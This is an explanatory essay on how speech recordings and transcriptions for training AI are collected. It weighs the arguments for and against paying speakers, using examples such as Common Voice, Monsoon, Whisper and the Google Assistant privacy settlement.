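# Paying People for Speech Recordings and Annotations Used to Train AI

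## How speech datasets are made and who does the work

A speech dataset is a collection of recorded speech, usually with transcripts and a few facts about each speaker, that developers use to build and test speech software. Most of the demand comes from speech recognition, which turns speech into text for uses such as dictation, subtitling and voice assistants, and speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, which produces an artificial voice from written words. *Speakers* supply the voices, and *annotators* transcribe, check or label other people's recordings. Anyone who does either for money is a *data worker*. Some speakers earn money for their recordings and some volunteer, but many others don't know that a developer copied their speech from the web.

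Developers train a speech recognition system by giving it recordings paired with transcripts and adjusting it until its output matches the transcripts. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. More audio lowers the error rate, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Monsoon* (Banga, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's recognition model, halves in a language with every sixteen-fold increase in hours of training audio. At that rate, a language with 100 hours needs 1,600 to halve its error rate and 25,600 to halve it again, which explains much of the demand for recordings.

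Untranscribed recordings can still be useful to developers, though a recognition system also needs some transcribed ones. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's researchers built a recognition system for more than 1,600 languages in two stages. They began with 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, hid short stretches of it, and trained a network to pick out the missing piece from among a hundred wrong candidates. This teaches a network the patterns of speech but not spelling, so they then trained it on transcribed recordings. The paper's stated total for these is 120,710 hours, but the components in the same table add up to about 178,000.

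Recordings for speech synthesis must meet more requirements than those for speech recognition. According to *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), they need a transcript, a reliable match between each stretch of text and its sound, and a consistent speaker. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) therefore collected speech for the two purposes separately in *WAXAL*, which covers 27 African languages. They had 5,021 people describe pictures in their own surroundings for recognition, while 103 voice actors read prepared scripts in a studio for synthesis, averaging about 2.4 hours each. The studio work is close to a performance, and the resulting synthetic voice may sound like the actor.

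### One sentence, from prompt to release

*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that recorded speech in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, and paid people in every role.

A speech project first needs sentences for people to record. Where archives have too little text, native speakers translate sentences from English or Swahili, or sentence writers make them up. Local mobilisers, often respected figures in the community, then look for people who fit the project's quotas for sex, age and district. Each recruit reads the project's terms and consents before opening an account. Consenting to the use of one's data is separate from transferring rights in the recording, and a project may ask contributors for both. Contributors to Monsoon, a set of speech collections in Indian languages, give informed consent and also grant rights for model training and distribution.

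The speaker picks a sentence in a phone app, waits while the app measures the background noise, reads the sentence aloud, plays the clip back and submits it. An annotator called a validator listens for noise, fluency and the right language, then accepts or rejects the clip. More senior reviewers audit the validators' decisions. Because the speaker read from a text, the clip already has a transcript. If the speaker talks freely instead, a transcriber writes down every word and marks long pauses and switches between languages, and a checker reviews the transcript.

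Finally, project staff split the clips into training and test sets, with each speaker in only one set so that models are tested on voices they weren't trained on. They then publish the dataset or deliver it to the client.

Most people along this chain earn something in a paid project, but speakers and validators in volunteer projects usually work for free while the platform's staff receive salaries. Large developers often hire other companies to gather the data. Meta commissioned part of its Omnilingual data from vendors, which collected recordings and transcripts in 348 languages. When a vendor is involved, the developer's budget per hour of speech is a poor indicator of how much the speaker was paid.

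### Read speech, spontaneous speech and two meanings of an hour

Read speech is quick to collect and cheap to check. Recordings of spontaneous speech, in which people answer a question, describe a picture or chat with a stranger, contain hesitations, unfinished sentences and traffic noise. In the Kenyan project, validators rejected roughly 1.5 to 5 percent of read recordings and 6 to 17 percent of spontaneous ones, depending on the language.

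Developers accept the extra labour because people do not talk the way they read. Banga and colleagues compared two versions of the same Whisper model, one that other researchers had trained largely on read speech and one trained on Monsoon's conversations. On independent recordings of spontaneous speech in six Indian languages, the first had error rates above 32 percent in every language, while the second stayed below 17 percent. The training recipes differed somewhat, so the data may not explain the whole gap, but the two models performed about the same on test sets drawn from the first model's own sources.

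Projects measure their output in validated hours, each of which is sixty minutes of speech that has passed the checks. Producing one can take a speaker much longer than an hour. Clips of read speech in the Kenyan project lasted six seconds on average, so an hour of audio required 600 clips. If choosing, reading, replaying and submitting each clip took twenty seconds, a hypothetical but not slow pace, those 600 clips would take three hours and twenty minutes. In pilot trials, Wanzare and colleagues found that about 350 read sentences filled an hour of raw audio, but a validated hour required 800 to 1,000. A speaker who planned on 350 sentences would therefore underestimate the work by more than half. Rejection rates of 5 percent or less are too low to explain the gap, though trimmed silence may account for part of it.

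Many projects pay a *piece rate*, a fixed sum per sentence, clip or validated hour. A speaker's *effective hourly pay* is what she is paid, minus costs such as mobile data, divided by all the hours she spent, including unpaid ones. With the invented timing above, $15 per validated hour comes to $4.50 per hour of work before costs, and less if validators reject any clips.

The more a project filters its recordings, the more hours it has to record for each hour it publishes. About 67 percent of the audio recorded for Monsoon survives screening and transcription, and only around a tenth of that is selected for publication. Each published hour therefore requires about fifteen recorded hours, of which about ten are verified, so a contract has to specify whether payment is for recorded, verified or published hours. Monsoon's transcripts also go through five levels of correction. At each level one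 annotator edits and another verifies, so annotators may go over a single segment ten times.

### Four ways to obtain speech

A developer can ask volunteers, pay speakers, copy speech from the web, or keep what its own products record.

The best-known volunteer collection is Common Voice, which had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages, 25,886 of them validated, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). Monsoon, a current example of paid collection, has 24,472 hours from 41,947 speakers in its seven main corpora. The distinction between volunteer and paid collection is not always clear. The Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois team that records people with diverse speech patterns, calls its contributors "paid volunteers" on its *About the project* page.

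Datasets made from web audio can be far larger. *YODAS v3* (Chen, Takamichi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1.1 million hours in 147 languages from YouTube, about 28 times the size of that Common Voice release. It includes only videos that the uploader had put under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to reuse a work, but the uploader may not be the person speaking. Datasets of this kind also involve few human annotators. People wrote the subtitles for just 3.7 percent of the data in *YODAS v3*, down from 20 percent in the previous version, and YouTube's software generated the rest. Developers also use web audio to build systems that generate speech. *Emilia2* (2026), made for this purpose, contains 229,000 hours from podcasts, livestreams, interviews and similar sources.

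Speech recorded by products is the hardest to quantify. A voice assistant has to record speech to respond to it, and the company may keep the audio to improve its recognition software. In a class action over Google Assistant, the plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded people who had not spoken the wake phrase and that Google used the audio to improve its speech recognition. Google denies this, and the court did not decide who was right. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* does not give the number of hours recorded. Chen and colleagues report that companies' internal speech datasets can exceed 10 million hours, but they do not break that figure down by source, so it does not show how much came from customers' devices. The plaintiffs also alleged that outside contractors received some of the recordings. If so, annotators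 may have been paid to work on speech from people who received nothing for it.

### What sets a voice apart

Unlike someone who draws boxes around cars in photographs, a speaker leaves a personal trace in the data. Projects commonly replace names with code numbers, as the Kenyan one did, but the voice remains. Diack and colleagues ran their studio recordings through a network that reduces a voice to a list of numbers, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Recordings of the same speaker scored 0.79 on average, while different speakers typically scored around 0.25. Studio recordings make voices easier to match, but the gap is wide enough that software could plausibly link an unnamed clip to a podcast or voicemail by the same person. The terms of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) forbid users to try to identify speakers, which implies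 that identification is possible. Data protection law calls a person whom a record can identify a *data subject* and gives that person rights over the record.

Developers can also use a recording to generate new speech in the speaker's voice. Current systems can clone a voice from a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). In the listening tests in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), longer clips improved the likeness only slightly. People rated it 3.87 out of 5 when the system had two seconds of the original voice and 4.03 when it had eight. The average read clip in the Kenyan project is six seconds, which would be long enough. The synthetic datasets in the paper on children's speech each use 80 voices cloned from existing collections, with 200 new utterances per voice. A contract for a cloned voice therefore has to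 set a price for speech that has not yet been generated.

If a speaker withdraws, a project can delete their files from its server, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who already hold the material. Removing a recording's influence from a trained model is even harder. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time, and no particular group of them holds one person's recording, so deleting the file doesn't change the model. The sure way to do so is to retrain it without that speaker, which is expensive for the developer. Researchers are working on cheaper ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is difficult to prove that any of them has fully worked. Both the people who agree to be recorded and those who set the price should assume that the decision is close to permanent.

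### Wages, licence fees and compensation

People use "paying speakers" for three quite different transactions.

Transcribers and validators mostly receive a wage, which is payment for time and effort. It is sometimes paid by the hour and often as a piece rate in place of an hourly one. The natural way to judge a wage is to compare effective hourly pay with the legal minimum wage or with a *living wage*, an estimate of what a decent life costs locally. Whether the payer must meet the legal minimum depends on the worker's *employment status*, meaning whether she is legally an employee, self-employed or something in between.

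A licence fee pays for permission to use something that already exists, however long it took to make. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania gives its members access to new speech and text collections and charges non-members a licence fee (LDC, 2026). The buyer pays such fees to the distributor, and speakers receive a share only if the original agreement provides for one, for instance as a *royalty*, a further payment each time a recording, dataset or cloned voice is sold or used. A single payment can also cover both work and permission, so a sum that looks generous as a wage may be low for a permanent licence. Monsoon's contributors receive pay and grant rights under the same arrangement, and the paper does not separate payment for an hour of conversation from payment for later use of their voices.

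Compensation comes after the fact, for harm or for use without permission, as in the Google Assistant settlement. Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that a judge approved the deal on October 13, 2026, and that about 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people with privacy claims $2 to $10. Apple had agreed to a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026).

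These sums do not depend on how much speech was involved. Under the formula in the court's notice, a claimant gets four points for each eligible device, up to three devices, and a member of the privacy group gets one point. Someone who bought three smart speakers therefore gets twelve times as much as a housemate who bought none, even if only the housemate spoke to them.

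## Deciding whether speakers should be paid

Most arguments about paying speakers come from debates about other kinds of data. Economists made the case for payment with search queries and social media posts in mind, and much of the case against it came from disputes over donated blood and health records. Social media users produce data while doing something else, and hospitals create records to treat patients, but a speaker who reads sentences into a phone does so only to make the dataset. Some of the arguments are therefore stronger for speakers, while others hardly apply.

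### Recording as work

The simplest argument for payment is that recording speech takes time and some skill, and that anyone who asks for another person's time and skill should pay for them. If both premises are true, a developer owes speakers money no matter how much the recordings turn out to be worth.

The best-known argument for paying people for their data covers data of every kind. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies treat data as capital they created by watching people, and so overlook users' part in creating it. In a Brookings Institution commentary with the same title, Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors explain that users get so little because a few large companies buy most of the data and have so few rivals that they can hold the price down, which makes them monopsonists. These companies also buy less data than they would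 in a competitive market, so society loses useful data. The commentary proposes "data labor unions" that could strike and vouch for the quality of members' data, and recommends that regulators consider a minimum data wage.

In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2024) replies that most of this activity does not look like work. People ordinarily think of work as effortful and important, in contrast to leisure and idleness, and posting holiday photos hardly fits that description. Jonker nevertheless ends up close to the proposal he examines, because labour law exists largely to protect people with little bargaining power, and platform users also have little.

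Jonker's doubt is weak when applied to recorded speech. A speaker in a collection project follows instructions, meets a specification and re-records clips that a validator rejects, which is work in any ordinary sense. The second premise is easier to attack, since people give skilled work to charities and open-source projects without being wronged. It needs an exception for people who freely choose to give, and the argument about gifts below depends on how wide that exception is.

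### A share of the profit

It is doubtful that speakers should share in a developer's earnings just because its product could not exist without recorded speech. A carmaker cannot do without steel, but it pays the steelworks a price and keeps the profit. Most employees also receive a wage and no share of the profit. So there has to be some further reason to give speakers a share rather than just a price.

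One possible reason to pay speakers is that a recording never becomes wholly separate from the person who made it. Jonker makes this point in arguing that data shouldn't be treated as a commodity like oil, because it remains about somebody. Another is that an unpaid speaker resembles an investor, who contributes at the start and should gain if the venture succeeds. Jonker describes a similar proposal, in which users would hold a financial security in return for their data. On this view, a speaker who was already paid well for her time has a weaker claim to a share of the gains than one who worked for nothing.

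Relying on this argument is also risky for speakers because many speech datasets never make a profit, especially in languages with few paying customers. Speakers promised only a share of the profit from such a dataset would earn nothing for their work. Karya, an Indian data company, avoids this problem by paying speakers for the recording and promising them royalties as well.

### Risks that outlast the session

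A speaker risks being identified or having their voice cloned for as long as copies of the recording exist, while the developer gets the benefit. If people who put others at risk for their own gain should compensate them, the developer owes the speaker compensation for that risk on top of a wage.

Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professional voice actors about such risks. The actors described or feared copies of their voices being used in erotic content and offensive political messages, and cloned voices being used in financial fraud. Very few had a lawyer or a union to turn to. The paper gives LibriSpeech as an example of an early dataset. Researchers assembled it from audiobook readings by hundreds of people, years before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Professional actors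 have more recordings in circulation than most speakers, and more income to lose, so the interviews are useful evidence of what can go wrong but a poor guide to how often ordinary contributors are harmed.

Paying speakers for this risk is difficult because nobody knows how large it is. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, points out that people who tagged photos of their friends in 2009 could not have known that companies working with police would use those photos for facial recognition ten years later. Privacy risk also grows as others combine data from different sources. A fee set at the time of recording is therefore close to a guess, and it does nothing to prevent the harm. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues want privacy, reputation and accountability protected alongside the older trio of consent, credit and compensation.

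This reply changes what the developer owes more than it reduces it. A contract that forbids cloning removes much of the risk if the developer controls access to the recordings and can enforce the ban. If the project instead puts the files online for anyone to download, the speaker still bears the risk and still has a claim to be compensated for it.

### Who can afford to volunteer

Recording speech takes time and often uses mobile data. If the work is unpaid, people who are short of either will contribute less, and speech recognition tends to work worse for people whose speech is scarce in the training data. Unpaid collection can therefore produce software that works worst for poor people. This is a reason to pay speakers even if developers owe them nothing, because the aim is to protect the software's future users.

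Payment alone won't balance a dataset, though. A flat fee attracts the people it matters most to, perhaps students in one town, and an app can't reach people without smartphones, however much it pays. *Ownership of individual-level health data, data sharing, and data governance* raises a similar concern that privately run health databanks may miss vulnerable people who have little contact with health services. The Kenyan project addresses the problem directly with quotas for sex, age and district, and payment makes it possible to fill them with people who could not otherwise spare the time.

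### How little one speaker adds

Opponents of individual payment often assume that a contributor should be paid the value her data adds. Since one person's data adds almost nothing, they conclude that the developer owes her almost nothing. Viljoen calls one person's data "essentially valueless" and treats this as a reason why individuals bargain so badly over it.

Suppose 3,000 people each read 300 sentences, at twenty seconds a sentence. Each person works for 100 minutes, and together they record 900,000 sentences, or about 1,000 validated hours at the Kenyan project's rate of 800 to 1,000 sentences an hour. Suppose also that the seller divides the entire sale price equally among the speakers, leaving nothing for validators, staff or software. The prices below are invented.

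| Total sales | Share per speaker | Per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $2 | $1.20 |
| $60,000 | $20 | $12 |
| $600,000 | $200 | $120 |

These figures are averages, and the marginal contribution of one speaker is smaller still. Under the sixteen-fold rule cited in *Monsoon*, the error rate is proportional to H^(−1/4), where H is the number of training hours. Removing one speaker in 3,000 cuts H by about 0.033 percent and raises the error rate by a quarter of that, 0.008 percent. A system that got 20 percent of words wrong would now get 20.0017 percent wrong, or one more mistake in every 60,000 words, which no customer would notice. The rule is only a rough guide to such a small change, and a speaker with a rare accent would matter more, but the first half of the objection is plainly right.

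If 1,500 of the speakers leave together, however, the same rule gives an error rate of 23.8 percent. The product becomes noticeably worse, even though each speaker could truthfully be told that her own departure made no difference. Lanier and Weyl want unions because a group can withhold something valuable even when no single member can.

The calculation estimates how much a speaker could expect from a share of revenue, but it doesn't determine what the developer owes for her time. A large cotton farm has to pay a picker for an afternoon's work even if that work hardly changes its output. If $3 an hour were a fair local wage, each speaker in the example would be due $5 for her 100 minutes, or $15,000 for all of them, regardless of sales. Sales of $60,000 would cover that and leave $45,000 for everything else. Sales of $6,000 would leave the project $9,000 short before it had paid any validators,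 so it would need a grant, a higher price or fewer recordings.

### Payment and the wish to give

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donation with the partly commercial system in the United States. He argued that a market in blood discourages people from giving it and lowers its quality, because a donor who needs the money has a reason to hide an illness. Applied to speech, the argument is that some people want to help their language or other people with the same disability, and payment would turn their gift into badly paid work, so a project that introduces payment may lose its most careful contributors. Prainsack and Forgó (2022), in *Why paying individual people for their health data is a bad idea*, also expect payment to reduce altruism.

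Some experimental evidence supports Titmuss. The economists Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson reported in 2008 that offering about $7 cut the share of women willing to become blood donors by almost half, but had no significant effect among men. The drop among women disappeared when people could choose to give the $7 to charity. A speech project could offer speakers the same choice at little extra cost.

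The argument also holds only if people would have donated without pay. *Just data?*, an article on data-driven medicine, describes motives for sharing health data that range from self-interest to a wish to contribute to science, and there is no reason to expect speakers' motives to vary less. Many people who take paid recording work would not have done it for free, so paying them does not replace a donation.

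The case for asking speakers to donate recordings also depends on who uses them. *A solidarity paradox* argues that health data citizens gave out of solidarity now feeds a global commercial economy, and that people find it hard to tell who benefits. Similarly, a speaker may record for her community and later find the clips in a company's product. Titmuss's argument is strongest for an archive that the speakers' own community runs and uses. A company that sells recordings can't fairly appeal to it, particularly when everyone else involved is paid a salary.

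### Money as pressure

In research ethics, *undue inducement* means an offer so attractive that it leads people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. The worry about paying for speech recordings is that the risks are long-lasting and hard to understand, and a poor person may be unable to turn down the money, so her consent is not really free.

European regulators share part of this concern. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, adopted a draft of *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) in April 2026 and opened it to public comment. As the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the guidelines, researchers must assess financial incentives carefully so that they do not undermine voluntary consent. This requirement does not ban payment, and it may not apply to commercial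 collections because the guidelines concern scientific research.

Concern about undue inducement is a weak reason to pay speakers less, because a lower rate saves the project money without making the recordings any safer. A recording that is too risky to ask of a poor person for $20 is still too risky to ask for free, and paying an ordinary wage doesn't make a recording dangerous if it is safe enough for volunteers. The better response is to reduce the risk by limiting who can use the recordings and for what.

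The size of the payment still matters when it buys rights as well as time. Where $5 is a normal wage for 100 minutes, it gives speakers little reason to ignore a risk. A speaker offered $200 for the same session, on condition that she lets anyone clone her voice, might ignore the risk. A project can pay her in full for the session whether or not she agrees to cloning, and offer any cloning fee separately so that she can think it over at home. It should not demand the wage back if she later withdraws.

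### Privacy for those who can afford it

Critics of data markets also warn that paying for personal data will make privacy depend on income, because people who need money will sell their data while others keep theirs. Prainsack and Forgó predict this for health data. The University of Vienna's *Why paying individual people for their health data is a bad idea*, a summary of their article, reports that they would rather tax companies and return some of the profits to people and communities. Viljoen agrees that payment puts the most pressure on those least able to forgo the income, and adds that it can erode the privacy of people who sold nothing.

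Several European bodies have rejected treating personal data as merchandise. In 2015 the European Commission proposed consumer rules for digital services that people "pay" for with their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises privacy in the EU institutions, objected in its *Opinion 4/2017* (2017). It accepted that a market for personal data might well exist, "just like there is, tragically, a market for live human organs", but held that legislation should not endorse it. La Quadrature du Net (2017), a French digital rights group, reported that the European Parliament then agreed that personal data "cannot be compared to a price". The European Data Protection Board repeated that personal data is not a tradeable commodity in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay Models* (2024). *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) defends the view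 on philosophical grounds, treating data as an extension of the person who produced it.

Both opinions concern what people give up to get a service. The 2017 opinion was about people giving data instead of money, and the 2024 opinion was about large platforms that charge users who refuse tracking for advertising. Neither considers a company that pays someone to make recordings, so they should not be read as prohibiting payment to speakers. The principle that data protection is a fundamental right still applies, and Viljoen describes European law as making that right inalienable. A speaker in the EU who accepts a fee therefore keeps her rights over her personal data, whatever the terms of the contract.

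The privacy argument is an objection to collecting the data rather than to paying for it. Refusing to pay does not keep anyone's voice private if the developer records it anyway or copies it from the web. A tax on data companies returns money to the public but leaves the person who did the recording without a wage.

### People who never recorded anything

Viljoen's main objection is that data about one person is useful because it reveals something about others. She imagines Adam, a former gang member who posts a picture of his tattoo online and labels it as a gang sign. A company trains recognition software on such pictures, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and even approves of the result, but no payment to him would protect Ben, who had no part in the deal. Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the data collector vertical, and the relation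 between that person and everyone who resembles them horizontal. She argues that privacy rights and payment schemes both deal only with the vertical relation.

Selling voice recordings can likewise affect people who took no part in the sale. Suppose 500 people from a border region sell recordings of their dialect, and an immigration authority uses software trained on the recordings to judge where asylum seekers come from. The asylum seekers bear the consequences of a sale they knew nothing about. Others can benefit too. If the same recordings lead to good dictation software, every speaker of the dialect can use it, including those who weren't recorded.

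Supporters of payment respond to this objection by proposing collective bargaining. RadicalxChange's *Data Dignity*, a statement from an organisation Weyl founded, accepts that data is "always deeply social" and calls for people to decide jointly how others may use it and at what price. This answers part of the objection. A union of the 500 speakers could refuse to sell to the immigration authority, but it would be accountable to its members, who do not include the asylum seekers. Viljoen wants public, democratic institutions that represent everyone a dataset affects.

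People who record or annotate speech still have a claim to a wage, even though others affected by the project may also deserve a say in it. Questions of pay and say can arise in the same project. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) studied efforts at Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, to settle both contributors' pay and their say over the data.

### Three cases

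A farmer spends 100 minutes reading 300 sentences for a company that will sell the dataset. The company owes her a wage because she worked to its specification, even though her clips have only a tiny effect on the finished model. The pressure argument is a reason to keep cloning rights out of the basic agreement, not to withhold an ordinary wage. If a community archive had asked her instead, and she understood that it would not sell the recordings, she could reasonably choose to do the work unpaid. The archive should still offer to cover her mobile data.

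Next, suppose a developer copies a podcaster's archive of 200 hours. She made the episodes for her listeners, and the copying took none of her time, so the wage argument gives her only weak support. The arguments from profit and risk are the basis of her claim, and they favour a licence fee. That fee would be modest if the money were split equally by hours. Her archive would make up less than 0.1 percent of a collection the size of *Emilia2* (229,000 hours), so she would receive about $870 of a hypothetical $1 million. Arguments about gifts and undue inducement don't apply, because she gave nothing and nobody made her an offer. Her strongest complaint may be that nobody asked her permission. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EDPB's July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI acknowledge that scraping typically happens without people's knowledge or consent. Her guests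 have the same complaint, and a fee paid only to her would not help them.

The third speaker is one of 40 people who still speak a language fluently. If all 40 record for the same length of time, the rule used above implies that losing her would raise the error rate by about 0.6 percent, some 75 times the effect of losing one speaker in 3,000. She is also much harder to replace. The marginal-value objection is therefore much weaker in her case, but the market price of her recordings may still be close to nothing because a language with 40 speakers has few customers. Basing her pay on sales would badly undervalue her work, a problem that a wage for her time would avoid.

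Gifts and the interests of the group also matter most in her case. She may want to record for her grandchildren and find an hourly rate faintly insulting. The other 39 speakers, and the descendants who hope to learn the language, have a stake in who uses it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, raised that issue when it criticised OpenAI for training Whisper on Māori speech from the web. A project can offer her a proper wage and let her refuse it or give it to the language school. If she accepts, that settles what the project owes her for her time, but permission to sell the recordings is a matter to discuss with both her and the community.

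## Using volunteered or web-sourced recordings

Developers can obtain speech without paying the speakers by asking people to donate recordings or by using *web-sourced audio*, which is speech copied from online videos, podcasts or archives without an arrangement with each speaker. Volunteers have agreed to contribute, but developers still have to consider how much unpaid work they are accepting and whether the volunteers understand the terms. Most people in web-sourced audio haven't agreed to its use, so developers who copy it have to explain why they didn't ask for permission.

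### How Common Voice works

Mozilla Common Voice adds a language when someone requests it. People translate the website, collect sentences, and then record themselves reading them. Other visitors listen to the clips and vote on whether each one matches its text. Mozilla publishes a new release every three months. The collection had almost 39,000 hours in December 2025, and the June 2026 release added 598 hours of read speech.

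Mozilla publishes most of these recordings under CC0, a declaration by which a rights holder gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may use them for any purpose, including commercial ones, without paying or crediting the speakers. Volunteers therefore can't choose who uses their recordings, for example by allowing schools but not advertisers.

Since October 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation, developers have needed an account on its data-sharing platform, Mozilla Data Collective, to download Common Voice datasets, and have had to accept the platform's terms. The terms of the March 2026 English dataset also ban re-hosting, although CC0 normally allows redistribution. Such conditions can bind people who accept them, but they probably don't bind someone who gets a copy elsewhere, because CC0 leaves little copyright to enforce.

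Some communities wanted a stricter licence than CC0 that would reward contributors and limit reuse by global companies, but at the time they could only accept CC0 or leave (Krewer, 2023). Krewer's report, *Creating community-driven datasets*, reviewed the Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda collections for GIZ, the German development agency. Mozilla Data Collective now lets communities set their own terms. In December 2025, Mozilla Common Voice announced two Dholuo datasets, one under CC0 and the other under a different licence.

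The case for openness is still serious. EM Lewis-Jong, Common Voice's product director, told the Mozilla Foundation that open data lets researchers keep up as languages change. It also lets a start-up in Kigali use the same recordings as Google without hiring a lawyer, though the two don't benefit equally because Google has far more computing power.

### A few minutes or several days

How much each volunteer contributes varies greatly by language. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (Lau, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted the speakers in version 17 of Common Voice, including those whose clips nobody had yet validated.

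| Language | Speakers | Total hours | Average hours per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92,325 | 3,507 | 0.04 |
| Belarusian | 8,291 | 1,765 | 0.21 |
| Swahili | 1,452 | 1,085 | 0.75 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,131 | 2,384 | 2.11 |
| Macedonian | 19 | 23 | 1.20 |

The average English speaker recorded a little over two minutes of audio, or about 26 five-second clips. At the twenty seconds of work per clip assumed earlier, that is less than ten minutes' work, and few people would expect a wage for it. The average Kinyarwanda speaker recorded more than fifty times as much, or about 1,500 clips of the same length, which comes to more than eight hours of work.

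Averages also hide how much of the recording a few people do. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,769 hours in December 2025. Among its 6,654 speakers, the Gini coefficient for validated clips was 0.941. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything.

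We would get roughly that figure if, for example, 67 people, or 1 percent of speakers, had recorded 95 percent of the validated clips in equal shares. Each would have made about 9,700 accepted clips, which is 54 hours of work at twenty seconds a clip. The real distribution will be less tidy, but some Pashto volunteers have clearly given far more than a spare half-hour. A project that can't pay everyone could at least watch for such people and offer them paid work.

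Many of the volunteers' recordings are also still waiting to be validated. Only 35 percent of the Pashto hours had passed validation, compared with 87 percent for Persian, and nearly 1.6 million Pashto clips still needed more votes. Volunteers prefer recording to checking, as Krewer also found in East Africa. For a volunteer project with a small budget, paying validators may add more usable speech than paying for new recordings, though it leaves the people who made the recordings unpaid.

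### What the volunteers received

Kinyarwanda was among the largest collections on Common Voice. Its contributors received no regular pay, and neither did those who recorded Kiswahili and Luganda. According to Krewer, organisers across the three languages instead offered items such as mobile data bundles of up to 5 gigabytes, earphones, snacks and small prizes for top contributors. Some events also included training in digital skills or a talk on artificial intelligence.

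The Rwandan organisers borrowed from *umuganda*, the monthly day on which Rwandans gather to build roads and schools. According to the Solutions Journalism Network, they held recording sessions at universities, tech hubs and community spaces, and described the benefits of voice technology in people's own languages. The appeal to a public purpose was sincere, and many contributors may have been glad to help. But while umuganda produces a road that the neighbours will use, the organisers couldn't promise that anyone would build something useful from the recordings. Krewer acknowledges that the benefits were indirect and uncertain.

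Other people in the project did receive money. GIZ contracted Digital Umuganda, the start-up that coordinated the Kinyarwanda work, and people who recruited and trained Kiswahili contributors received an honorarium. Mozilla Common Voice's *Call for Applications* similarly offers honoraria to approved "community facilitators" who run programmes. There is a reasonable case for paying organisers, since they put in many hours and a project can't easily do without them, but it means that a budget line for "community honoraria" doesn't show that any speaker was paid.

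When only the top contributors win prizes, everyone else has worked for nothing, and even the winner may have earned very little per hour. Krewer advises organisers to watch for contests in which a small prize becomes people's main reason for taking part. Rewards for quantity can also lower quality. More than half of the early Kinyarwanda recordings failed validation, for reasons including background noise, poor microphones and misuse of the recording button. Giving a mobile data bundle to everyone who attends is safer, because it covers a real cost and doesn't reward rushing.

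### From audiobook readers to YouTube

Unpaid speech was important to recognition research well before Common Voice. LibriSpeech, released in 2015, contains about 1,000 hours of English from LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. The volunteers place their recordings in the public domain, which gave the researchers permission to use them, although many of them probably had audiobook listeners in mind. Jahani and colleagues credit LibriSpeech with speeding up research but note that it covered only one language and one style of speech. VoxPopuli later added recordings from the European Parliament, where speakers knew they were speaking in public.

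OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, broke with this practice. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web that already had transcripts, and did not release the recordings. According to its paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, most of the supposedly Welsh translation data was English that software had mislabelled. A developer that doesn't know which language its speakers are using is unlikely to know who they are or how to reach them.

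Later collections are larger still, and some are more careful about copyright.

| Collection | Source of the speech | Hours | Stated basis for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (2015) | Volunteer audiobook readers | About 1,000 | Public-domain recordings |
| Whisper's training data (2022) | The web | 680,000 | None for the audio, which OpenAI didn't release |
| Common Voice 24 (2025) | Volunteers reading prompts | 38,932 | CC0 |
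| *YODAS v3* (2026) | YouTube | 1.1 million | Creative Commons licence chosen by the uploader |

The main defence of web audio is that it is cheap and already exists. If OpenAI had paid speakers $15 for each of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training audio, it would have spent $10.2 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a company of OpenAI's size. Finding the speakers would have been harder, because a single hour may include a host, two guests and a caller. The cost argument is therefore a good one for a small research group, but a large company would mainly be saving itself the trouble of asking speakers.

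### Māori speech and the question of coverage

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, responded to Whisper in an essay by its staff, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They call a single model that transcribes many languages "ground-breaking" but object to how its makers obtained the speech. Willison (2023) quotes their central questions: where the developers got Indigenous data, "who gave them access to it", and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result.

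Te Hiku raises these questions about Whisper and also about FLEURS, a Google dataset that includes Māori. Three native speakers recorded each sentence in FLEURS, and they knew they were making recordings. Te Hiku's criticism therefore applies to more than scraping, because an individual's consent, or even a fee, doesn't settle who may decide for a people whose language others once tried to suppress.

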